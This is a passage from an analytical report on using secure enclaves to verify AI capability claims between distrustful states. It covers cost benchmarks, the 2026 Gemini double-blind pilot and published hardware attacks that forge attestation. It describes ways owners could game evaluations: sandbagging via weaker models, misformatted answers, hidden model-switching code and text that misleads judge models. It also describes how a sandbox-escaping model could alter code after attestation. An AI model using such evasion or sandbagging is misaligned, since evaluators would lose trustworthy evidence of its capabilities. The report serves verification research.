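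The model's owner can learn from repeated answers too. Entrants in machine-learning competitions repeatedly submit predictions for a test whose answers the organiser withholds. Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that entrants can adapt to their scores until the scores no longer reflect real skill. On a standard leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Their alternative publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The error then grows at most with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, for *k* submissions and *n* test items.

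That bound helps little with only 100 tasks. For ten submissions, the cube root is already 0.28, or 28 percentage points before a constant factor. An enclave hides the questions as well as the answers, so an owner learns less from each run than a competition entrant does. But an owner who wants a "no" could submit a strong model and then slightly weaker ones until the answer changes, to find the most capable version that still passes as below the threshold. Allowing only one run per claim, on weights the owner has committed to, avoids this.

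### Scores and costs in the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These run on ordinary processors without a GPU, so the team compressed the weights to 4 bits each. It sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (the multiple-choice test described earlier), XSum (short summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, the team ran the same compressed model on ordinary cloud machines and the 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

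| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

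The same model's MMLU accuracy ranges from 48.6 to 52.6 per cent across the first three columns, which shows how much an attested score can depend on chance. With a threshold of 50 per cent, two of the runs would have crossed it and one would not. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to random sampling, although the settings they list include a fixed seed. An enclave would have signed any of the three results as a faithful run.

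Accuracy was 7.5 points higher on the GPU than in the enclave. The team attributes the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. The enclave model's score also depended on answer format, since about one in ten of its answers did not fit the expected form. Without those answers, its accuracy was 57.4 per cent. An owner claiming that a model had not crossed the threshold could exploit a grader that rejects misformatted answers by training the model to give correct answers in the wrong format.

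The paper's introduction and conclusion both say the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. That figure compares the $0.12 GPU run with a $2.61 run on a CPU without an enclave. The enclave run cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave reduced speed by only a tenth, but it required a machine twice as expensive because part of the machine must stay outside the enclave to run the host system.

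At the prototype's speed, the 100 million tokens of the hypothetical evaluation would take one machine about 20 months and cost $5,800. The L40S GPU would need about six days and $120. However, the hypothetical evaluation involves a much larger model and much longer texts than the 8-billion-parameter model and short texts in these benchmarks. In 2026, evaluators ran double-blind tests on a commercial model, Google's Gemini.

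### GPU enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system on GPUs with enclave support to have an overhead "as small as 5×". They did not measure this, and other teams' results suggest that it is too pessimistic:

- Rajore and colleagues found about 1 per cent extra time for Llama2-7B on an Nvidia H100, based on ten samples.
- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent in throughput on the H100, which shrank as inputs grew longer and more requests ran together.
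- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with careful configuration, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.
- *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a throughput overhead of 35 to 62.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200.
- *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports that a simple PyTorch program on an H100 took 1.87 times as long inside the enclave.

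The results differ so much because the enclave hardly affects the arithmetic on the GPU. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data moving between the processor and the GPU, so it is proportionally smaller when each transfer leads to more computation. An evaluation can reduce it by running many tasks in parallel. Even if *EnclaveX*'s highest figure means that throughput fell by 62.8 per cent, the job would take 2.7 times as long, still well below the Cambridge estimate.

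Large models need several GPUs, but Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's enclave mode for the H100 worked only with a single GPU. Schnabl and colleagues reported the same limit. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on the B200 include encrypted traffic between GPUs, so newer hardware has at least partly removed this limit.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attested audits as a computationally efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. Attested audits are still more efficient after FlashProve, and they don't require an integer version of the model, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

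Rajore and colleagues also measured secure multi-party computation, which hides both sides' data without requiring either to trust a chip. Each side keeps its data on its own machine, and the machines exchange scrambled messages to compute the result. For Llama2-7B this took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long as in the enclave, and a test of 5,153 items would have required about 199 terabytes of messages. The most efficient systems of this kind also depend on both sides following the protocol honestly, which rival states could hardly take for granted.

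### A judge inside the enclave

The invented cyber test is easy to grade because the audit code only looks for a secret string. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might produce 100 written plans. Experts would normally read them, but then the experts, and perhaps their governments, would have the plans. Instead, a second language model inside the enclave could judge the plans, and the enclave would release only the number that pass or a single "yes".

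*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 proposal also known as "auditor in a box", shows how two parties that distrust each other could set this up. Both sign a plan that fixes which queries the judge may run on the data, and both must sign again to change it. The judge is an openly available model that carries out the plan inside an attested enclave. The proposal is about checking that AI companies monitor their customers' chats only for agreed purposes, but the same arrangement would suit a hidden test. Both states can inspect the judge and try it out beforehand because it is openly available.

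Rowstron's experiments give some idea of how reliable such a judge is. A model inspected the code behind 21 computer-science papers and answered questions about it. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered all 21 times that the code did not implement it. In an audit of Rowstron's own project, it found that a limit on questions, described in a draft of the paper, was missing from the code.

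The system was less consistent on judgements such as whether the code was complete or of production quality. Although these questions did not depend on the paper, 18 of the 63 answers (29 per cent) changed between the two runs. Rowstron reports less than 20 per cent, apparently counting all 105 answers. The changed verdicts were mostly borderline. The judge was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, running on Google's servers, and Rowstron only simulated the enclave. States could not send weapons plans to an outside company, so they would need an open model that fits inside the enclave.

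If a judge wrongly passes a share *a* of the bad answers and wrongly fails a share *b* of the good ones, a model that really solves *s* of 100 tasks gets an expected score of

*s*(1 − *b*) + (100 − *s*)*a*.

With *a* = 15 per cent and *b* = 5 per cent, a model that solves 45 tasks scores 51 and appears to have crossed the threshold. With *a* = 5 per cent and *b* = 25 per cent, a model that solves 62 tasks scores about 48 and appears to fall short. The states could estimate both rates on harmless answers that experts from each side have graded, and adjust the passing score. These estimates may not hold for the real test, because many open models avoid dangerous subjects and might refuse to grade the plans.

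An open judge also lets the model's owner plant misleading text more easily, because the owner can run its own copy of the judge, find wording that reliably misleads it, and train the model to include that wording. Choosing one of several judges at random, after the owner has committed to the model's weights, would force the owner to find wording that works on all of them. Rowstron relies instead on a signed record of everything the judge read, so anyone who later examined it could find the trick. That may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but a state might accept the risk. Someone would also have to read the record, which in this case contains the weapons plans. The two states could keep it encrypted under a key that neither holds alone, have a second model grade the answers again if the states disagree, and let human experts read only the answers that the two judges grade differently.

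## The 2026 double-blind evaluations of a Gemini model

The Cambridge prototype ran an openly available model on public benchmarks, so neither side had secrets to protect. In July and August 2026, Google DeepMind loaded a commercial model into an enclave, and two outside organisations tested it there with unpublished prompts. The participants call this a double-blind evaluation because the evaluator does not see the weights and the model's owner does not see the test. OpenMined, a non-profit that had rehearsed the procedure two years earlier, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the runs.

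### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used public stand-ins for Anthropic's own model and the institute's confidential test. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The model ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

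The trial was mainly about how two organisations agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data into the enclave, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 per cent of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving code for five rows of data. Participants found so much technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. The researcher who wrote the evaluation could see the model's full architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model.

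### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the enclave

On 27 August 2026 the partners announced two evaluations with real secrets on both sides. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Those prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

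AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had obtained them under non-disclosure agreements and did not share them widely even within the working groups that define the benchmark's hazards. An unused set rules out earlier contamination, and the enclave is meant to prevent a leak during the test. AVERI should therefore be able to reuse the prompts, which zero-knowledge proofs do not usually allow.

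Trask and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "frontier class", which is generous. When Google released the stable version in July 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. It suited the pilot because it fits on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The GPU was in a Google Cloud machine whose Intel processor uses a technology called TDX to encrypt the memory of the whole virtual machine.

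As far as Trask and colleagues know, no two organisations had previously protected a proprietary model of this class and a closed benchmark from each other in this way. They mention a precedent in medicine, where MLCommons' MedPerf platform evaluated encrypted imaging models in Google's enclaves.

### Approving code that neither side can fully read

In the basic protocol for an attested run, both sides can read all the software, and only the data are secret. This arrangement is difficult with a commercial model because the code that runs it is also a trade secret, and the evaluator may want to hide how it grades. OpenMined's design lets each side work with code it can only partly read.

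Each side can start by uploading a mock, a fake version of its asset with the same interface. In the invented case, the model's owner might upload a tiny model that accepts the same input and returns gibberish, and the testing state might upload a practice system with a trivial weakness. Each side then debugs its own code against the other's mock, because a crash during the real run would be hard to diagnose when nobody can look inside the enclave. If the model has a standard chat interface, the two sides can skip the mocks.

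Both sides then upload their real code and data, and the enclave runs nothing until both have reviewed and approved the code. They also decide in advance who receives the result. Whoever launches and pays for the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

Either side may black out parts of its code before the other reviews it. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations on an agreed list. The idea is that even a very secret model consists of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which open-source libraries such as PyTorch and Jax provide, and that the secret is how the developer combined them. Adding two tables cannot open a network connection, so if the hidden code contains only such operations, the evaluator knows that the code cannot send the prompts out, even without knowing what it calculates.

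An allow-list restricts where data can go, but it does not show that the code runs the intended model faithfully. Using only additions and multiplications, hidden code could switch to a second, weaker model whenever a prompt involves breaking into a computer. The check would therefore protect the testing state's tasks but would not help that state detect a false claim that the model had not crossed the threshold.

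The result could also carry private data out of the enclave. If the model's owner receives it, hidden inference code could write the tasks into it. If the evaluator receives it, the evaluator's hidden code could copy weights into it. Trask and colleagues therefore want the evaluator's list to exclude operations that would leak the owner's property, but they do not publish a list. Limiting the result to a few bits, as the Cambridge design can, would restrict both kinds of leak.

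The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Running Gemini using only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could not inspect and the allow-list did not cover. Google's model server communicated with the other software through a local channel instead of a network, which helps, but that alone would not stop uninspected code from opening another connection.

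### What came out

In the general design, the enclave sends aggregate results to the evaluator, but in this run AVERI decrypted the model's replies and had its staff grade them. The public learned that the method works from start to finish but learned nothing about the model. Trask and colleagues do not report scores, the number of prompts or the running time. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few quantitative ones.

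Grading outside the enclave is a serious weakness for a threshold claim, because the attestation covers the run but not the count of solved tasks. Google cannot check AVERI's grading without seeing the prompts and replies. If the invented evaluation worked this way, the testing state would see how its rival's model carries out attacks, and it could announce 62 solved tasks, or 48, and no one could contradict it. Grading inside the enclave would solve both problems. If the test needs human graders, the enclave could sign a hash of the prompts and replies before releasing them, so that a neutral expert could later regrade the same transcripts.

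Even a published score would have been little evidence of capability, because AVERI's prompts test whether a model produces harmful content, and a model that refuses every request does well regardless of what it knows. Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. AVERI could have looked for a substitution by sending harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the replies.

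The pilot did not measure the overhead of running in an enclave either. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article about the H100. The measurements in the previous section suggest that the figure is realistic for a well-configured H100.

### Connecting a hash to source code

Someone who has read the source code can use the hash in an attestation report only if they know that the hash belongs to that code. To check this, they compile the source themselves and see whether they get the same file, bit for bit. This works only with a *reproducible build*, a process that always turns the same source into the same file.

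Many builds are not reproducible. Slides from a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM (2024) list the usual causes, including timestamps, randomness and undeclared inputs. If a build writes the date into the file, copies built from the same source on Monday and Tuesday have different hashes. Developers can prevent this by fixing the version of every component and building in a sandbox that excludes other inputs.

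In the procedure Trask and colleagues recommend, each layer of software, from the firmware to the application, measures the next before handing over control. Each participant supplies a new random number that the attestation report must include, so that nobody can present an old report. Not every participant has to rebuild the software, because one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. A state could do the rebuilding itself.

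Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, including the processor's microcode. Trask and colleagues point out that every user of the hardware gets the same version, so a cloud company cannot prepare a special one for a particular victim. That should reassure a company more than a state, since an intelligence agency might be willing to use a back door that is in every copy.

AVERI also could not fully verify the pilot's operating system, which is part of a Google product called Confidential Space. Google publishes the source and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as inputs, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the image Google had published, but could not confirm for itself that the image came from the published source. If the keys affect only the signatures,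 Google could let outsiders rebuild and compare everything else.

An outside audit is a partial substitute. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to assess Confidential Space in spring 2025, according to the firm's *Public Report*. The firm tested the running system and reviewed the source code of the program that launches the user's software. Its findings apply to the versions it examined, so a later build would need a new review.

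### One company in several roles

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud host and the chip maker would have to collude to read an enclave's data or fake its computation. That is good protection for a hospital that rents a machine from Google. In the pilot, however, the enclave was supposed to protect the prompts from the model's owner, which belonged to the same company as the host.

| Role | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot with AVERI |
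|---|---|---|
| Model's owner | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Owner of the test | UK AI Safety Institute | MLCommons |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Processor maker | AMD | Intel |
| GPU maker | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Checking of attestation reports | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google, with Nvidia software for the GPU |
| Coordinating software | OpenMined | OpenMined |

The rehearsal, in which nobody had anything to lose, separated the roles better than the real evaluation did.

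Google's role in the attestation makes this more serious. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* explains that a virtual security chip signs the measurements with a key that Google's attestation service trusts, and that service then evaluates the evidence. In the recommended procedure, each participant instead verifies the report independently, without relying on a central service. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement requires more trust in Google.

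In principle, then, Google could have cheated without Intel's help by building an altered operating system that copied the prompts and using its own services to vouch for it. There is no sign that Google did this, but AVERI could not have ruled it out by technical means. Google could not see the prompts without deliberately subverting its own systems, so *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) overstates the protection when it says that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

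The organisations also have ties to each other. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and one of them, Andrew Trask, also lists OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the evaluation and refuses cash from leading AI companies, although it accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

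There were still good reasons to accept the arrangement for a pilot. Trask and colleagues treat the remaining gaps as later engineering work. They compare the enclave with the usual practice, in which evaluators send the company readable prompts and rely on contracts and a promise not to keep logs. Their main worry is that prompts will leak into training data by accident. The enclave protects well against that, because someone would have to subvert it on purpose. Google also had little reason to subvert it for a cheap, year-old model whose score nobody planned to publish, and doing so would have risked a scandal.

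### Whether a rival state could accept it

A state checking a rival's claim has to plan for deliberate cheating. If the rival hosted the enclave, built its operating system and verified its reports, it could read all 100 tasks, have experts solve them and submit their answers as the model's. To claim falsely that a model had not crossed the threshold, it could run a weaker one. The attestation would then give little more assurance than the rival's word, so a distrustful state could not reasonably accept the pilot's arrangement. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind evaluations to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies, which is also where attempts to subvert them are most likely.

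Some of the problems have partial remedies. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Intel's attestation service was generally available as an independent verifier for Confidential Space. NCC Group (2025) had already tested attestation with both Google's service and Intel's. It is unclear whether AVERI could have used Intel's service, because an earlier Google Cloud page listed it for a different family of machines from the one in the pilot. Using it would remove Google from the verification, but Google would still host the machine and build the operating system. Intel would also be verifying reports from its own chips, and the Chinese government might see little benefit in trusting one American company instead of another. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone can operate an attestation service, so the states could run their own verifiers.

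A cloud company may open up more of its software for a customer with enough influence. Lugani and Narjala report that Apple's private AI service on Google Cloud uses an open-source host system that the two companies developed together. Two governments could demand at least that much openness from a cloud company.

Where to host the machine is harder to settle. In the pilot, the weights never left Google's cloud, so the enclave mainly protected the evaluators. If the testing state hosted the machine, the model's owner would have to place its weights in a rival's building and hope that nobody there could extract the chip's keys. A neutral country could host it instead, but each state would depend on that country's ability to keep the other's intelligence services away from the hardware.

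### From one GPU to a frontier model

Trask and colleagues name GPU clusters as the next step. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s and leave none for the computation. Every GPU would need a valid attestation, and every connection between GPUs would need encryption, because a single compromised GPU could expose part of the weights or the test.

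Encryption also does not hide when the GPUs communicate or how much they send. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that these patterns could reveal proprietary information about the model. They might also reveal something about the test. For example, if the model is a mixture of experts, an owner who hosts the cluster could watch which sub-networks receive traffic and perhaps infer what kind of tasks the model is working on.

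Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could also help test advanced models on cybersecurity. They speculate that if such a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. But they also warn that an administrator who can log in could change the code after the enclave has issued its signed hash. A model that broke out of its sandbox could do the same, because the measurements record software as it loads and do not automatically register later changes in memory. Stopping the model would require separate monitoring that it could not disable.

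The participants found people's time a greater obstacle than computing power. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as the 2024 trial had suggested. They want standard procedures that eventually need almost no human work, with a simple signal like a browser's lock icon. Such procedures would suit routine commercial audits, which are in growing demand. MINT Research notes that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. But someone has to decide when the icon appears, and rival states would want to examine the code themselves.

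Both states could do most of that work before any dispute begins. Once they have reviewed and rebuilt a standard enclave image, including the harness and grader, its hash identifies it. Before a later evaluation, they would only need to compare hashes and review whatever had changed, such as a new GPU driver or the code for a new model.

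## Physical attacks on enclaves and reliance on chip makers

Comparing hashes in advance helps only if nobody can forge the hardware's signature on them. In autumn 2025, university researchers forged such signatures for recent Intel server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to one server, and the state hosting an evaluation would have that access. Even if nobody tampers with the machine, the verifier depends on the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the signing keys and writes firmware that outsiders cannot rebuild.

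### Three attacks on server memory

An enclave encrypts data on the way from the processor to the memory modules to prevent anyone tapping the wires from learning anything about it. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt deterministically, which means that as long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to this weakness. Those two attacks and WireTap all use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

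Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the WireTap attack to extract the key that signs attestation reports for SGX, one of Intel's enclave technologies, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, an attack by a Belgian and British team, reached protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven, where most of that team works, says the interposer costs less than €50 and warns that the attack leaves no trace. Among Intel processors, both attacks affected only third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

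The group behind WireTap then attacked servers with the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes experiments on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The team extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date. A forger with such a key can sign a report about any software on any computer, even one with no enclave. The stolen key works for TDX, the technology that encrypted the memory in the Gemini pilot. On AMD's processor, the team recovered a program's signing keys from inside an encrypted virtual machine, despite a new feature called ciphertext hiding. AMD added that feature to stop software from observing the encrypted data, and it does not protect against someone who taps the memory directly.

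TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the team did not report extracting a key from a GPU. Using forged Intel reports, the team presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another. This let a language-model application pass the attestation check while running without any enclave protection. A verifier relying on the GPU's report therefore also has to trust the processor next to it.

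Earlier research priced such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought second-hand parts and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The lower price worries cloud companies because hobbyists can now afford the attack. It matters more to a verifier that the attack works on recent, fully updated servers, since a state could always have afforded $170,000.

### Threat models and fixes

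Intel replied that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its protections. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. An older form of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because it varied the encryption with every write, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 256 million parameters at 16 bits each. Server versions cover up to a terabyte.

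In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) introduced another interposer, which exploits the fact that these processors can check that data in memory decrypt correctly but not that they are the latest version. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its price at under $200 and describes the effect on AMD as more limited. Both companies again said the attack was outside their threat models.

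In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, an attack that broke AMD's enclaves without physical access to the hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time. AMD issued firmware fixes and, in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10. That score counts lost integrity but not lost confidentiality, although the attack also let the host read protected memory.

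A second software attack reached the root of trust. An AMD chip derives its signing key from a root secret *s* in a way that depends on the firmware version. Apart from some later steps, the secret for version *v* is *s* hashed 255 − *v* times, so version 11 uses a value hashed 244 times and version 10 uses one hashed 245 times. Someone who steals version 11's value can hash it once more to get version 10's, but someone who steals version 10's cannot recover version 11's. A flaw in old firmware therefore should not endanger reports from newer firmware. However, someone who has *s* can calculate the key for every version.

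In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted *s* from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current enclave technology. Their result contradicts Trask and colleagues' assurance that a machine cannot misreport its firmware version and that verifiers can therefore protect themselves by rejecting old versions. Because a Milan machine can misreport its version, a verifier has to reject all Milan processors to be safe.

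AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step of the attack as a legacy problem that the company fixed in 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second step needed no action because it depended on the first. That reply makes sense only if the new firmware stays installed, but Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can reinstall the old firmware, as anyone hosting the server could.

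Chip makers sometimes fix attacks that they call out of scope. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a physical attack on the chip's security processor. AMD had begun issuing firmware updates against it in November 2025 as an extra precaution. Firmware updates cannot, however, replace the encryption circuits that TEE.fail exploits.

### Why possession matters more between states

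*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes an enclave as separating the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. This usually works in a commercial cloud, because the cloud company rarely cares what result a customer's program produces and would lose business if customers caught it stealing their data. A likely attacker is a dishonest employee, who has little time with the machine and has to avoid notice. Chip makers can reasonably rely on the data centre's guards to stop that kind of attack.

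Under a threshold agreement, the state that hosts and guards the server may have a reason to attack it, because it wants a particular score. It can take the server to a laboratory, spend months on it, and practise on identical servers first. It has no reason to publish what it learns, so published attacks show only the minimum that a state could do.

A forged report breaks integrity, because the model's owner could sign a score of 62 without running any model. A host that can read the enclave's memory would learn the other side's secret tasks or weights.

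A breach of secrecy can lead to forged reports, as when Chuang and colleagues read a signing key from memory and used it to forge them. A forged report can also break secrecy. In the Cambridge protocol, the report would contain the forger's public key, so the forger could decrypt everything the other state sent.

States that suspect a forged score can repeat the evaluation on other hardware. But nobody can take back copied weights, and replacing leaked tasks means building a new test.

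Because some of these attacks leave no trace, publishing a new one also casts doubt on older reports. Suppose that in September 2025 a state had accepted a rival's claim that its model had not crossed the threshold, based on a report from a fifth-generation Xeon. When TEE.fail was published in October, the state would have had to ask whether its rival had found the same attack earlier. Even a public log showing when the report appeared could not prove that nobody had the key by then. The states would do well to treat an attestation as temporary and agree in advance to repeat it if someone breaks the hardware.

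### The manufacturer's keys

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction, explains that a verifier must trust AMD to have put no back doors in the silicon, kept its root keys safe, written firmware without exploitable flaws, and distributed authentic certificates. Verifiers depend on Intel and NVIDIA in much the same way. Anyone who controlled the certifying keys could certify a signing key that had never been inside a chip, and reports signed with that key would pass every mathematical check.

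Outsiders can check little of this themselves. Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects its root secret, so they had to reverse-engineer the protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's enclave system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

Attestation has a further gap for large models, which need several GPUs. On NVIDIA's B300 machines, a customer can verify that each GPU is in its protected mode. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that attestation cannot yet cover the software that manages connections between GPUs, its configuration, or the tables that route data between GPUs.

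The manufacturer also learns of flaws before most verifiers do. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025 and published it eight months later. Such delays are normal and give the company time to prepare a fix. But when states use attestation to verify each other's claims, a government with influence over the manufacturer could learn during those months how to forge a report that its rival would still accept.

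Suppose an American developer claims that its model has crossed the threshold and presents a valid report from Intel and NVIDIA chips. A Chinese verifier can conclude that either the agreed software produced the score, or someone with access to the machine or the manufacturers' keys forged the evidence. How far the report should change its mind depends on the ratio

P(valid report | claim is true) / P(valid report | claim is false).

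If the verifier thinks a false claim has a one in a thousand chance of coming with a valid report, the report multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by up to 1,000. If it thinks Washington has a 20 per cent chance of getting the manufacturers' help with a forgery, the report multiplies the odds by at most 5. A verifier who started at even odds would then be at most 83 per cent confident, which may justify further talks but hardly a costly halt. None of the attacks above involved a dishonest manufacturer, but the verifier's estimate depends as much on its view of American politics as on the security of the chips.

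An American verifier would have the same difficulty with a report from a Chinese chip. It also could not assume that an American chip in a Chinese data centre was safe. Shen and Qin, who work at institutions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reported their findings to AMD, but another team might not.

Using the verifier's own chips would remove the verifier's doubts about the manufacturer but give the model's owner new ones. If the American developer loaded its weights into an enclave on a Chinese chip, it would have to trust that the Chinese government could not read them. If the chip were American, the Chinese government would have to trust the US government with its hidden tasks and the result.

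### Running the test on several vendors' enclaves

The states could run the same evaluation on enclaves from three manufacturers, so that a flaw in one design would not decide the result. Suppose a cheating prover has a 0.1 chance of being able to break each enclave, independently of the others. If the states accept a crossing claim only when all three enclaves report at least 50 solved tasks, the prover has to break all three, and the chance of being able to do so is 0.1³ = 0.001.

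Using several enclaves has the opposite effect on secrecy. Every enclave needs the weights and the tasks, so an attacker can steal them by breaking any one. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, almost three times the risk with a single enclave. For example, Chuang and colleagues read the memory of a single machine in Secret, a blockchain system, and obtained the master key that all its enclaves shared.

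Requiring all three enclaves to agree also makes it easier to block a true claim, because an attacker who can break any one of them can forge a low score there. The probability that an attacker can break at least one is again 0.271. If the states accept the majority result, an attacker needs to break two enclaves to block a true claim or to pass off a false one, and the probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The three machines would have to run an integer version of the model with the same random seeds and identical practice systems, because otherwise honest runs could also disagree.

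These figures depend on independence, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 give reason to doubt it:

| Attack | Access | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Attestation key extracted | None reported |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Protected memory exposed | Protected memory exposed |
| TEE.fail | Physical | Attestation key extracted | Signing keys read from a virtual machine |
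| DDRop | Physical | Reports forged | More limited interference |
| Fabricked | Software | None reported | Memory exposed, reports forged |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Software | None reported | Root secret extracted |

Both software attacks exploited mistakes specific to AMD, so a second vendor would have helped. Three of the four physical attacks affected both companies, because they made similar compromises to encrypt large amounts of memory quickly. A state that hosts all three machines can also use what it learns from one to attack the others.

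A small shared risk is enough to remove most of the benefit of using three enclaves. Suppose each enclave still fails with probability 0.1, but half of that risk comes from a weakness common to all three. The probability that all three fail together is then about 0.05, fifty times the 0.001 for independent failures. The probability that at least one fails drops only from 0.271 to about 0.19.

The assumed failure probability of 0.1 is also too low for a host that already has a working attack. If each fails with probability 0.9, all three fail with probability 0.729, and at least one is almost certain to fail.

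Systems with different processors may still share other parts. The 2024 rehearsal and the Gemini pilot used different processors but the same type of NVIDIA GPU, so a flaw in that GPU would have affected both. Adding more American vendors would not reassure a Chinese verifier who worries about pressure from the US government. Adding a Chinese chip would help more, but its design might not be fully independent. The Chinese server processor maker Hygon, for example, started from a design licensed from AMD.

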